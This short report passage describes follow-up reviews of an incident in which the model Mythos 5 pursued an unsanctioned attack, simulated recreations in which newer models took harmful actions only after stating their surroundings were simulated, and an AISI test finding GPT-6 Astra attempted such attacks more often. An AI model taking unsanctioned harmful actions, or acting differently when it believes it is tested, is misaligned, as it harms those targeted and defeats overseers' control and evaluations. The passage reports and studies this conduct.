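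AISI's later review, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and drew wider lessons about models' behaviour and oversight. Separately, Anthropic recreated its own Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and tested newer models on it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

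AISI also turned the incident into a new test, this time in a simulation. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models had.
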